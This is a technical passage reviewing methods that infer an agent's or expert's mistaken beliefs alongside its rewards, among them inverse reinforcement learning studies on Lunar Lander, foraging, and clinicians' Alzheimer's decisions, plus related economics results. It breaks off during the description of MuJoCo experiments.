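Even perfect knowledge of how often a person chooses each action may not be enough to infer their beliefs. Suppose pressing a button ends a game in a win worth 10 points, a draw worth 5 or a loss worth 0. One player is certain of a draw, and another thinks a win and a loss are equally likely. Both value the button at 5 points, so they behave identically. A second task in which a draw is worth nothing would tell them apart, because the first player would value the button at 0 and the second would still value it at 5.

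In the earlier example with 10 states and 3 actions, the dynamics contain 270 unknowns, because the 300 transition probabilities must sum to 1 for each state and action. The person's behaviour provides 20 numbers per task, so the analyst would need at least 14 tasks to have as many numbers as unknowns, and more if some tasks provided overlapping information.

When the data come from only one task, the fitted beliefs can be absurd. For example, the analyst could explain every action a player takes on the way to a target by supposing that the player expects each one to lead straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect decisions on several tasks with different targets.

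They also try restricting the beliefs to errors about which action does what:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}} P(s' \mid s, a^{\text{int}})\, f(a^{\text{int}} \mid s,a).$$

Here $a$ is the action the player takes and $a^{\text{int}}$ is the one the player would have taken with perfect knowledge of the controls. If a player presses the down button believing that it moves left, $f$ gives "left" a probability of 1. This restriction rules out many strange explanations, but also some real errors, such as thinking that one press moves two squares when no button does.

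Economists also need restrictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis servers in which the reward is known, but the researchers still have to limit the form of the servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the next point.

### Simulated players with scrambled buttons

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players whose beliefs they had chosen. The players moved around a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target, and mixed up the four direction buttons. One player's confusion was the same everywhere, while another's varied from square to square.

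With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the fitted beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Restricting them to beliefs in which the player confuses one action with another helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

In another simulation, players had to steer an object to a target. The arrow keys changed the object's velocity, but the player thought that they changed its position and that the object had no inertia. In one dimension, with position $x$, velocity $v$ and key press $u$, the real and believed rules were

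$$\text{real: } x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t,\;\; v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t; \qquad \text{believed: } x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t + u_t,\;\; v_{t+1} = 0.$$

The player kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. From these failures on 49 tasks, the method recovered the believed rule correctly.

A third simulation tested the second stage, inferring a new reward. Standard IRL, which assumed that the player knew what the buttons did, failed to learn useful rewards. The same algorithm succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred in the first stage. The experiments on counterfactual IRL lacked a test like this, in which the expert had false beliefs and the researchers could check the inferred reward against the true one. However, the simulated player followed the noisy-choice rule that the method assumes, and its confusion was of the easier kind.

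### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which players fire a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine training tasks. After 9 to 18 practice attempts, each person played 45 times without help and 45 times with it. The order varied between people so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

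The assistance didn't need to know the player's goal. When the player took action $a^h$, the computer worked out what the player expected to happen and chose the action most likely to make it happen:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde P(\cdot \mid s_t, a^h_t) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid s_t, a)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The beliefs used to help each person came from the unassisted play of earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues later fitted each person's own play separately and checked that the result was the same.

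To infer the players' beliefs, the researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics, which has seven parameters including engine power and game speed, and estimated how much weight players put on each setting. Game speed mattered far more than the other parameters. The players' actions made more sense for a slower game, in which the lander would move more gently, than for the one they were playing.

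With assistance, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$). They also rated their agreement with statements about the game from 1 to 7. These are some of the average ratings:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
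| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". The low rating for improvement without help somewhat supports the assumption that players' beliefs stayed fixed while the researchers collected the data.

The improvement is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. The study had no condition in which a computer slowed the lander without using the fitted beliefs. A player who knows the real speed but reacts late might also act like someone who expects a slower game. Asking players to predict where a drifting lander would be a second later could help distinguish slow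 reactions from false beliefs.

### What the reviewers asked

Three anonymous reviewers assessed the paper, and NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted it, published their reports on *Where Do You Think You're Going?*.

One reviewer pointed out that the introduction was mainly about IRL but most of the experiments were about assistance, and suggested asking people to try another task with the lander, such as hovering. The published paper has no such experiment, so Reddy and colleagues tested the second stage only on simulated players.

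Another reviewer thought it unfair to compare the method with standard IRL, which assumes correct beliefs, and wanted a comparison with a method that infers beliefs and rewards together. In the published paper's comparison, the joint method did better than random behaviour but much worse than the two-stage method, which had the advantage of first learning the player's beliefs on tasks with known rewards. The same reviewer asked how standard IRL would do if the player's beliefs were only slightly wrong. The paper doesn't answer this, because its simulated players have badly mistaken beliefs.

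The remaining reviewer doubted that many applications would meet the method's conditions. The analyst must want to know someone's reward, the person must be willing to demonstrate other tasks, and the person's beliefs must be substantially wrong. The reviewer also asked how, outside games, an analyst could get a person to pursue a specified reward.

I think this last question is the most serious, and it applies to Lunar Lander too.

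The reward that Reddy and colleagues used in the fit penalises speed and tilt as well as crashes. A player who wants to land between the flags but doesn't mind tilting has a different reward, and the method would attribute the tilting to the player's beliefs about the controls. It can therefore mistake an unusual goal for a false belief, while classic IRL can do the reverse.

### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

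Other researchers had already separated beliefs from real dynamics. In 2013, Golub, Chase and Yu used known goals to estimate the beliefs of monkeys operating a brain-computer interface, for tasks with linear dynamics. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate the reward, the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics from the same demonstrations. They maximise

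$$\sum_t \left[\log \pi_{R,\tilde P}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The first term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the actions, and the second measures how well the real dynamics explain what followed.

In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics and set $\tilde P = P$. This let them use the expert's choices as evidence about the dynamics. Their simulated expert crossed a map on which a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. If the expert takes long detours around the forest, an analyst can infer that moving through it is unreliable, even with few records of anyone trying. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier IRL methods to get good estimates, and its results also transferred better to a second map.

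Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, apply the same idea to medicine, with a known reward. They argue that clinicians can often say which outcomes are good, but that the body's response to treatment is much harder to specify. They look for dynamics under which, in each state, the treatments clinicians gave are within $\epsilon$ of each other in value and at least $\epsilon$ better than all the others. Infinitely many dynamics can satisfy these conditions, so the method produces a probability distribution over them instead of a single answer. In simulations and on intensive-care records of low blood pressure, it led to better decisions than the baselines, which included Herman and colleagues' approach.

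Benac and colleagues estimate the true dynamics, so they need the clinicians to be nearly right about them. If most clinicians wrongly think a drug is useless and avoid it, the method will treat their avoidance as evidence that the drug works badly, and there will be few records of its use to correct the mistake.

### Beliefs that change, and mistakes of other kinds

Later work relaxes the assumption that beliefs stay fixed. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) considers people operating an unfamiliar robot. The method uses their early attempts to estimate what they believed at the start and how their beliefs changed with experience.

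Some mistakes come from limited attention rather than false beliefs about dynamics. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who may overlook parts of the road, then fits a standard IRL model to 100 of the simulated drives, adjusting its rewards, discount factor and two kinds of random error. No combination captured the driver's behaviour adequately. A model that allowed only for false beliefs about dynamics could fail in a similar way, since a driver can know exactly how a car handles and still not notice an obstacle.

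Reddy and colleagues say that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, without further restrictions, an analyst can't tell whether an agent values an outcome highly or is too optimistic about reaching it. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) nevertheless infers both the rewards and the beliefs of simulated agents that can see only part of their surroundings.

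## Foraging agents and diagnosing doctors: inferring beliefs and rewards together

A doctor who suspects early dementia can see test results but not the disease, and an animal looking for food can't see into a closed box. Both have to act on probabilities. The standard model of their situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, which adds to the usual framework observations, $o$, and a rule, $O(o \mid s', a)$, for how likely each observation is when action $a$ leads to hidden state $s'$.

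The agent keeps a belief $b(s)$, the probability it gives to each hidden state. After every action and observation, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \tilde O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s \tilde P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The tildes mark the agent's own versions of the two rules. The agent may be wrong about how the hidden state changes or how reliable the evidence is, so it can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still misjudge the current state.

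Suppose that at each step, food has a 15% chance of appearing in an empty box and a 5% chance of disappearing from a full one. An agent thinks these figures are 20% and 10%. Two steps after it empties the box, the chance of finding food is 27%, but the agent thinks it is 34%. If finding food gives the agent a reward of 1, opening the box reduces its reward by 0.3, and the agent considers only the next step, it opens the box now. An analyst who assumed that the agent knew the true rates would conclude that opening the box reduces its reward by no more than 0.27.

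### Two boxes of food

These rates and costs come from a simulated foraging task in *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018). Inverse rational control infers an agent's beliefs and rewards together, without first watching the agent pursue a known goal. It assumes that the agent acts almost optimally for the task it thinks it faces. The agent knows the structure of the task, such as the number of boxes and that food comes and goes at fixed rates, but may be wrong about quantities such as the rates themselves.

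Let $\theta$ be a list of all the numbers the analyst doesn't know: the rates the agent believes in, how reliable it thinks the evidence is, and its costs and rewards. In simplified form, the analyst looks for the list that makes the observed actions most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid b^\theta_t).$$

$\theta$ appears twice because it determines both what the agent believes at each moment and how it acts on that belief. The true rates affect what the agent sees, but they don't appear because they add nothing to the inference once the analyst has a record of those observations.

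The analyst can't see the beliefs $b_t$ either. Wu and colleagues divide them into discrete levels and allow some random drift between neighbouring levels. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each belief was at each moment, given the current $\theta$, and adjusting $\theta$ to make the actions more probable.

In the test, the agent could move between two boxes and a resting place. A colour on each box gave an unreliable hint about whether it contained food. Each move cost 0.2, and resting earned 0.2. The agent had the wrong value for every parameter of the environment:

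| Parameter | True value | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| First colour parameter | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Second colour parameter | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The colours are more informative when their two parameters are further apart, so this agent trusts them slightly too much.

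From 5,000 steps of behaviour, the method found values close to the agent's own, and its estimates of the agent's beliefs about each box tracked the actual beliefs. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second agent with the estimated values. The second agent chose each action about as often as the first and waited about as long between attempts to open a box. This check is weaker because different combinations of beliefs and rewards can produce similar behaviour.

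The remaining errors may reflect that problem. Wu and colleagues mention a mismatch in which food appears more often and disappears less often, offset by a higher penalty for opening a box. This doesn't fit the values they list for the agent, which thinks food disappears faster than it does, so it isn't clear which comparison they mean. But an analyst who infers beliefs and rewards together should expect this kind of offset, because an agent that is more hopeful about finding food and more reluctant to open boxes may open them just as often.

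### Catching fireflies

Dividing beliefs into levels takes a lot of computation in large tasks. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* instead summarises a belief by its mean and variance. It also gives neural networks $\theta$ as an input and trains them to act well for every $\theta$ in a range. The analyst can then try different values of $\theta$ without re-solving the planning problem each time.

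The test task comes from neuroscience. A target, the "firefly", flashes briefly, and the agent has to move to where it was and stop. In the one-dimensional version, the agent gets no feedback on its own movement. If $\mu$ is its best guess of its position relative to the target and $\sigma^2$ is its uncertainty, then after an action $a$

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + g\,a, \qquad \sigma^2_{t+1} = \sigma^2_t + \sigma_0^2,$$

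where $g$ is how far the agent thinks one step takes it and $\sigma_0^2$ is how much uncertainty it thinks each step adds. An agent that thinks a step covers 1.2 metres when it covers 1 will take five steps towards a target 6 metres away and stop a metre short.

In one dimension, the agent's true parameters fell within the method's 95% confidence intervals in almost all cases. In two dimensions, the method also recovered the true parameters to within the expected error. The framework allows for unknown rewards, but the parameters described for these two tests concern movement and noise. The foraging test is therefore more direct evidence that the method can infer beliefs and rewards together, but its reported results come from a single simulated agent that behaved exactly as the method assumed.

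### A doctor who trusts a test too much

Three of the researchers behind counterfactual IRL also worked on a method called INTERPOLE, which leaves the reward out. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, describe a doctor by how she updates her beliefs about a patient and by which beliefs lead her to which action. Each action $a$ has a central point $\mu_a$ among the possible beliefs, and the doctor tends to take the action whose point is closest to her current belief:

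$$\pi(a \mid b) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\eta\, \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2\right).$$

A larger $\eta$ makes her choices more consistent. If "send home" is centred on a 10% chance of disease and "order a scan" on 50%, she switches between them at 30%.

Hüyük and colleagues tested INTERPOLE on a simulated doctor who underestimated how often a test misses a disease. She declared a patient healthy when she was about 90% sure, and INTERPOLE recovered this threshold. A rival method first estimated the test's true accuracy and assumed that the doctor knew it. It put her threshold at about 70%, mistaking the effect of her false belief about the test for a willingness to decide with less certainty.

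Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a test comes back negative for 60% of healthy patients and 40% of ill ones, but the doctor thinks it does so for only 20% of ill ones. Starting from even odds, two negative results make her

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.2^2} = 90\%$$

sure that the patient is healthy. A doctor with the right figures would be 69% sure.

Both explanations predict that she will stop after two negative results, so the analyst needs patients with mixed results to tell them apart. Suppose a patient starts with three positive results, and the doctor keeps testing. She will need four negative results to declare the patient healthy if she has the wrong figures and a 90% threshold, but five if she has the right figures and a 69% threshold. Her beliefs determine how much a positive result counts relative to a negative one, and changing the threshold doesn't affect that.

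INTERPOLE also uses the test results in the records. It searches for beliefs that explain both these results and the doctor's actions, so it favours beliefs that predict the results well. This biases the method towards inferring that the doctor's beliefs are correct, although it doesn't require them to be.

Hüyük and colleagues then applied INTERPOLE to records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. At visits six months apart, doctors decided whether to order an MRI scan, and the method estimated the probability they gave to the patient being healthy, having mild impairment or having dementia. In 6.5% of patients, a late scan appeared to make doctors almost certain immediately that the patient had deteriorated, which suggests that they could have found out earlier. The method also indicated that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed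 the doctors' estimated beliefs much.

These figures depend on beliefs that nobody could check. The model was also poor at predicting which visits led to a scan. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranked the visits, was 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. A neural network built only to predict the doctors' actions scored 0.61, so the records may not contain the doctors' real reasons. All nine clinicians in a survey preferred INTERPOLE's account of a patient's history to a plain list of tests and results, and seven preferred its decision boundaries to a reward function. Their answers show that the explanations are readable, but not that they are true.

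### Measuring optimism

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the analyst decide what to fix and what to infer. Its medical example fixes the reward, as the Lunar Lander study does, and infers traits such as optimism.

They start with a neutral set of probabilities, $\tilde\sigma(m)$, for the possible models $m$ of how the disease and the tests work. An optimistic doctor gives more weight to models under which her action would turn out well:

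$$\sigma(m) \;\propto\; \tilde\sigma(m)\, \exp\!\left(K(m)/\beta\right),$$

where $K(m)$ is the value she would expect if $m$ were true. The $\beta$ here measures optimism and is unrelated to the one in the noisy-choice rule. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and an action is worth 2 under one and 1 under the other. With $\beta = 1$, the doctor gives the better model a probability of 73%. With a very large $\beta$, she stays at 50%, and a negative $\beta$ makes her a pessimist.

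In a simulation, standard IRL failed to distinguish two agents that made diagnoses too early for different reasons. One overestimated how informative a test was, while the other read the tests correctly but needed too little evidence to make a diagnosis. Both tended to diagnose a disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased agent would have waited for a third. Under the true reward, a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good. Standard IRL estimated this ratio at 2.7 for the first agent and 2.6 for the second, which made both appear to care too little about mistakes. Jarrett and colleagues' method distinguished the two agents, but it was given the true reward, which standard IRL had to estimate.

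On the same Alzheimer's records, $\beta$ was 3.86 for all patients together, 601.74 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 920.70 for women and 2,265.30 for patients over 75. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that doctors are much less optimistic about the higher-risk groups, and even less optimistic about the oldest patients.

The scale exaggerates some of these differences. In the example with two models, a $\beta$ of 3.86 would put 56% on the better model, while the other three values would put between 50.01% and 50.04% on it. Those three groups are therefore practically identical. Doctors seem close to neutral about them and mildly optimistic about the group with a $\beta$ of 3.86.

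Even that depends on the assumed reward. Jarrett and colleagues assumed that a scan reduces the reward by 1 and that becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition adds 2.5, for every patient. If doctors value certainty more for some patients, they will order scans more readily for those patients, and the method may wrongly attribute this to optimism about what the scans will show.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

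In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an analyst who sees an agent's policy $\pi$ and wants to infer its reward $R$, without assuming anything about the reward or how the agent acts on it. They call everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the agent's false beliefs, biases and reasoning, the "planner" $p$, so that $\pi = p(R)$.

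For any reward whatsoever, some planner produces the observed policy. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. A doctor's behaviour therefore fits each of these explanations perfectly:

- She wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- At every moment, she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the worst action.

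Every explanation also has a reversed version that fits the same behaviour. A doctor who wants her patients to recover and plans well acts the same way as one who wants them to die and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows the whole policy. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the one described by the shortest computer program, doesn't help either. Any program that describes a correct planner and reward can also compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into one of the three explanations in the list. If the simplest explanation takes 10,000 bits and those lines take 100, each of these absurd explanations takes at most 10,100, and reversing an explanation adds little more than two minus signs.

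The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. The problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture. They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. People often reach similar conclusions about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

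### Assuming a family of possible agents

Inverse rational control avoids the impossibility result by considering only some planners. Every candidate agent acts almost optimally for some version of the two-box foraging task, which rules out an agent that hates food and plans as badly as possible. The candidates differ only in the values of about ten parameters.

Even a few unknowns can be impossible to infer from behaviour. The driver on the slower road has only two, the extra time he expects road B to take and how much he values the view, and his choice isn't enough to separate them. The forager's beliefs and costs are easier to separate because they affect its behaviour in different ways. A higher cost makes it demand better odds whenever it considers opening a box. The belief that food disappears quickly matters most after a long wait. Without other evidence, the chance of food in box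 1 rises towards 75% under the true rates, but the agent never expects more than 67%.

The method relies on the animal belonging to the family of models the analyst chose. If an animal opens boxes partly out of habit, the method will still return the member of the family that fits best, perhaps an animal that expects food to come back quickly. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* acknowledges that a good fit doesn't prove that a real animal belongs to the family. It proposes adding more parameters, which makes the calculation harder and the result less easy to interpret. Adding enough of them would also bring back the original ambiguity.

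Jarrett and colleagues explicitly present their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of what doctors do, chosen to answer a particular question. They make no claim about what doctors are actually thinking.

### How economists recover beliefs

Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs are correct. Charles Manski proposed instead asking people what they expect. Such surveys show that people's beliefs differ widely, which *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) uses to argue against models in which everyone shares the same correct beliefs. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) builds the average errors found in surveys into a model of people's decisions over time. It includes only errors about the economy as a whole, and still assumes that people are right about the risks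 in their own lives.

Without a survey of people's beliefs, an analyst can still learn about them from people's mistakes. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) studies experiments in which people weigh evidence and choose between two cages, A and B. If someone always chose the cage she thought more likely, her choices would reveal only which side of 50% her belief was on. Someone who makes more mistakes when the decision is close reveals more, because choosing A 95% of the time suggests a stronger belief than choosing it 60% of the time. With enough data and an assumption about the form of the noise in people's choices, the analyst can identify the beliefs in the paper's model, although in practice it can be hard to tell a false belief from a careless choice.

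The form of the noise is a substantive assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the noise to reasons that the person can see and the analyst can't, while many IRL researchers treat it as a preference for varied behaviour.

Other results specify what an analyst needs in order to recover beliefs and preferences together. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of how economists model competition between firms, reports one for companies that have to guess what their rivals will do. It requires an exclusion restriction, here a variable that affects a rival's profits but not the company's own. The result is as follows:

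If the exclusion restriction holds and the analyst has consistent estimates of a company's beliefs at two values of the variable, the data uniquely determine the company's beliefs and payoffs at every value. The analyst doesn't have to assume a formula for either.

A one-period example shows why two values can be enough. A restaurant chain decides whether to open in a town, and $b(x)$ is the probability it gives to a rival opening there too, where $x$ is the rival's distance from its nearest warehouse. Under the noisy-choice rule, the logarithm of the chain's odds of opening is

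$$q(x) = A + B\, b(x),$$

where $A$ is the value of opening without competition and $B$ is the effect of a rival. Suppose the analyst knows that $b$ is 0.2 in nearby towns and 0.8 in distant ones, for a rival that prefers remote locations, and observes $q = 1.5$ and $q = 0$. Then $B = -2.5$ and $A = 2$. In towns at a middling distance, $q$ is 0.75, so the chain must believe that the rival will open in half of them. If the rival really opens in 80% of them, the chain is mistaken.

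Researchers who applied this approach found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. When they assumed correct beliefs instead, they substantially underestimated the effect of competition.

The analyst still has to learn the company's beliefs at two values. A survey could supply them, or the analyst could assume that the company is right at those two values, which is a much weaker assumption than that it is right everywhere.

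The same survey describes a result by An, Hu and Xiao for a single decision-maker. When the decisions end at a known date, their key requirement is that payoffs and transition probabilities stay the same over time. In the last period, choices depend only on immediate payoffs, so if the person chooses differently in the same situation a period earlier, the difference must come from what she expects to happen next. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), which extends related methods to people with limited attention, notes that such results also need choices to vary enough and some variables to have restricted effects.

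When the decisions have no end date, there is no last period to compare with, so An, Hu and Xiao need the stronger assumption that the person has correct beliefs about one of the state variables.

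## An expert who is probably right: treating accuracy as a prior

Most doctors know roughly what their drugs do. An analyst who assumes that a doctor's beliefs are exactly right will mistake her errors for preferences, but one who assumes nothing about her beliefs can't separate them from her preferences. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues infer the reward and the subjective dynamics together, starting from a prior that favours accurate beliefs. A single number, $\lambda$, sets the strength of that prior.

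### How much accuracy to assume

Let $\theta$ contain the unknown numbers in both the reward and the subjective dynamics $\tilde P$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $\theta$ given the records $D$ is

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The product covers only the expert's choices. The recorded outcomes come in through the prior:

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_t \log \tilde P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

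A belief has a high prior probability if the recorded outcomes would not have surprised someone who held it.

Suppose a drug cured 60 of 100 patients, and the doctor's decisions are 150 times as probable if she believes the cure rate is 30% as if she believes it is 60%. With $\lambda = 1$, the prior makes the 30% belief about 200 million times less probable than the 60% belief, so the analyst concludes that the doctor is right about the drug and looks for another explanation of her decisions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prior makes the 30% belief only about 7 times less probable, so the analyst concludes that the doctor underestimates the drug.

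The analyst's prior on the expert's accuracy matters as much with a million patients as with a hundred, whereas a prior usually matters less as data accumulate. This is because twice as many similar records would double both the logarithm of the prior odds and the evidence from the doctor's choices.

### From free beliefs to correct ones

With $\lambda = 0$, all beliefs are equally plausible at the start. This is unrestricted joint inference. To prove that it can't separate beliefs from rewards, Wei and colleagues construct an alternative explanation. For any other beliefs $\tilde P'$, change the reward to

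$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\tilde P'(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, V(s').$$

If the new beliefs make the future after treatment look 3 points better, the new immediate reward for treatment is 3 points lower. Every action keeps its total value, so the expert behaves the same way.

As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the inferred beliefs have to match the best estimate from the records, $\tilde P = \hat P$, which is the correct-beliefs assumption. But this applies only to actions and situations in the records, because the prior doesn't directly constrain beliefs about a treatment that nobody gave.

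The size of $\lambda$ matters only when restrictions on the reward force the analyst to trade accuracy against fit. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, the formula for $R'$ gives a reward that fits the choices under any beliefs. The analyst can then choose the most accurate beliefs without losing any fit, so a tiny $\lambda$ gives the same answer as a huge one.

Counterfactual IRL has such a restriction, because it allows only one weight per outcome, but the prior still doesn't help with the aggressive doctor who thinks a drug has only a quarter of its true effect on tumours. Correct beliefs and weights of $-0.37$ and $-0.63$ explain her decisions about that drug perfectly, so with any positive $\lambda$ the analyst would choose them and wrongly conclude that she is cautious. Adding her decisions about radiotherapy would break that perfect fit, and the choice of $\lambda$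 would then affect whether the analyst attributes the misfit to a false belief or to random mistakes.

Wei and colleagues say that a very small $\lambda$ corresponds roughly to the method of Herman and colleagues. This is true of the method's general form, but Herman and colleagues set $\tilde P = P$ in their experiments, which gives the same objective as $\lambda = 1$.

### The algorithm

Wei and colleagues look for the single most probable $\theta$. To see how to adjust it, consider how a small change in $\theta$ affects the probability of an action:

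$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla Q_\theta(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, \nabla Q_\theta(s,a').$$

The expert's action becomes more probable when its value rises relative to the average for the current policy. Its value can rise because the reward changes, or because the believed dynamics change so that the action leads somewhere better. The algorithm, BM-IRL, adjusts both:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the recorded transitions. This is the starting point for $\tilde P$.
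2. Use reinforcement learning to improve the policy for the current reward and $\tilde P$.
3. Take a batch of recorded states. From each one, simulate a future that starts with the expert's action and another that starts with the current policy's action. Both then follow the current policy, and $\tilde P$ supplies the outcomes.
4. Adjust the reward so that it is higher in the futures that start with the expert's actions and lower in the others.
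5. Adjust $\tilde P$ so that the expert's actions lead to better states and the policy's actions lead to worse ones, while keeping the recorded transitions probable.
6. Return to step 2 and repeat.

The prior enters in step 5, where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the recorded transitions. Without the prior, the algorithm could explain the expert's choices by making $\tilde P$ unrealistically optimistic about their outcomes.

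Wei and colleagues also propose RM-IRL, a simpler version for strong priors. It compares the expert's recorded trajectories directly with simulated ones, and in step 5 it only makes the policy's futures worse.

### Preparing for the worst dynamics

A policy trained on a learned model can exploit the model's mistakes. If the records contain no patients on drug C and the model happens to predict that C cures everyone, the policy will prescribe C. Other methods often penalise the policy for entering situations where the model had little training data. Wei and colleagues argue that a strong prior on accuracy makes the policy cautious without such a penalty.

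Their argument starts from the noisy-choice rule, which gives $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and summing along the expert's real trajectories gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] + G.$$

The first term on the right is the reward that the expert collects in the real environment. $V(s_0)$ is the value that the learner expects from the starting state under $\tilde P$. $G$ measures how much $\tilde P$ overestimates the value of what follows the expert's actions:

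$$G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]\big)\Big], \qquad |G| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average divergence between the real and believed dynamics on the expert's trajectories, and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. A strong prior makes $\epsilon$ small, so $G$ is close to zero.

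The analyst can then improve the fit by lowering $V(s_0)$. The records constrain $\tilde P$ along the expert's path, so $\tilde P$ must predict worse outcomes elsewhere. The policy maximizes value under $\tilde P$, so it is optimized for the worst dynamics that the records allow. In the example, the model comes to predict that drug C fails, so the policy does not choose it.

In practice, though, a stronger prior isn't always safer. In experiments, Wei and colleagues found that giving the worst-case adjustment too little weight led to "severe model exploitation". In theory, however large $\lambda$ is, the records don't counteract this adjustment in situations they don't cover. But a neural network trained for a limited time may barely change in those situations if the adjustment has too little weight.

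### A small grid and three simulated bodies

Wei and colleagues first tested the effect of the prior on a grid of 25 squares, where the expert walked from the bottom left corner to the top right. The analyst had 100 trajectories of 50 steps each. Wei and colleagues expressed the reward as each square's probability of being the expert's target, so an ideal method would give the top right corner a probability of 1.

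| Method | Probability on the correct square |
|---|---|
| Dynamics first, then reward | 0.36 |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.21 |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.43 |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.41 |

All four methods gave the correct square the highest probability. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the inferred dynamics often included diagonal moves, which the real grid didn't allow. These moves tended to point towards the target, so in the inferred model the expert's route was partly explained by optimism about where each step would lead. A larger $\lambda$ reduced the number of diagonal moves.

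The larger tests involved controlling three bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. For each body, the analyst had 10 expert trajectories and one of three larger sets of transitions, which differed in how well they covered the expert's behaviour. This gave nine settings, and Wei and colleagues trained each algorithm five times in each setting.

They compared their algorithms with four others. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE imitate the expert without using the larger set of transitions. ML-IRL estimates the dynamics first and then infers the reward, with a penalty for uncertain situations. CLARE tries to match a weighted mixture of expert and other data.

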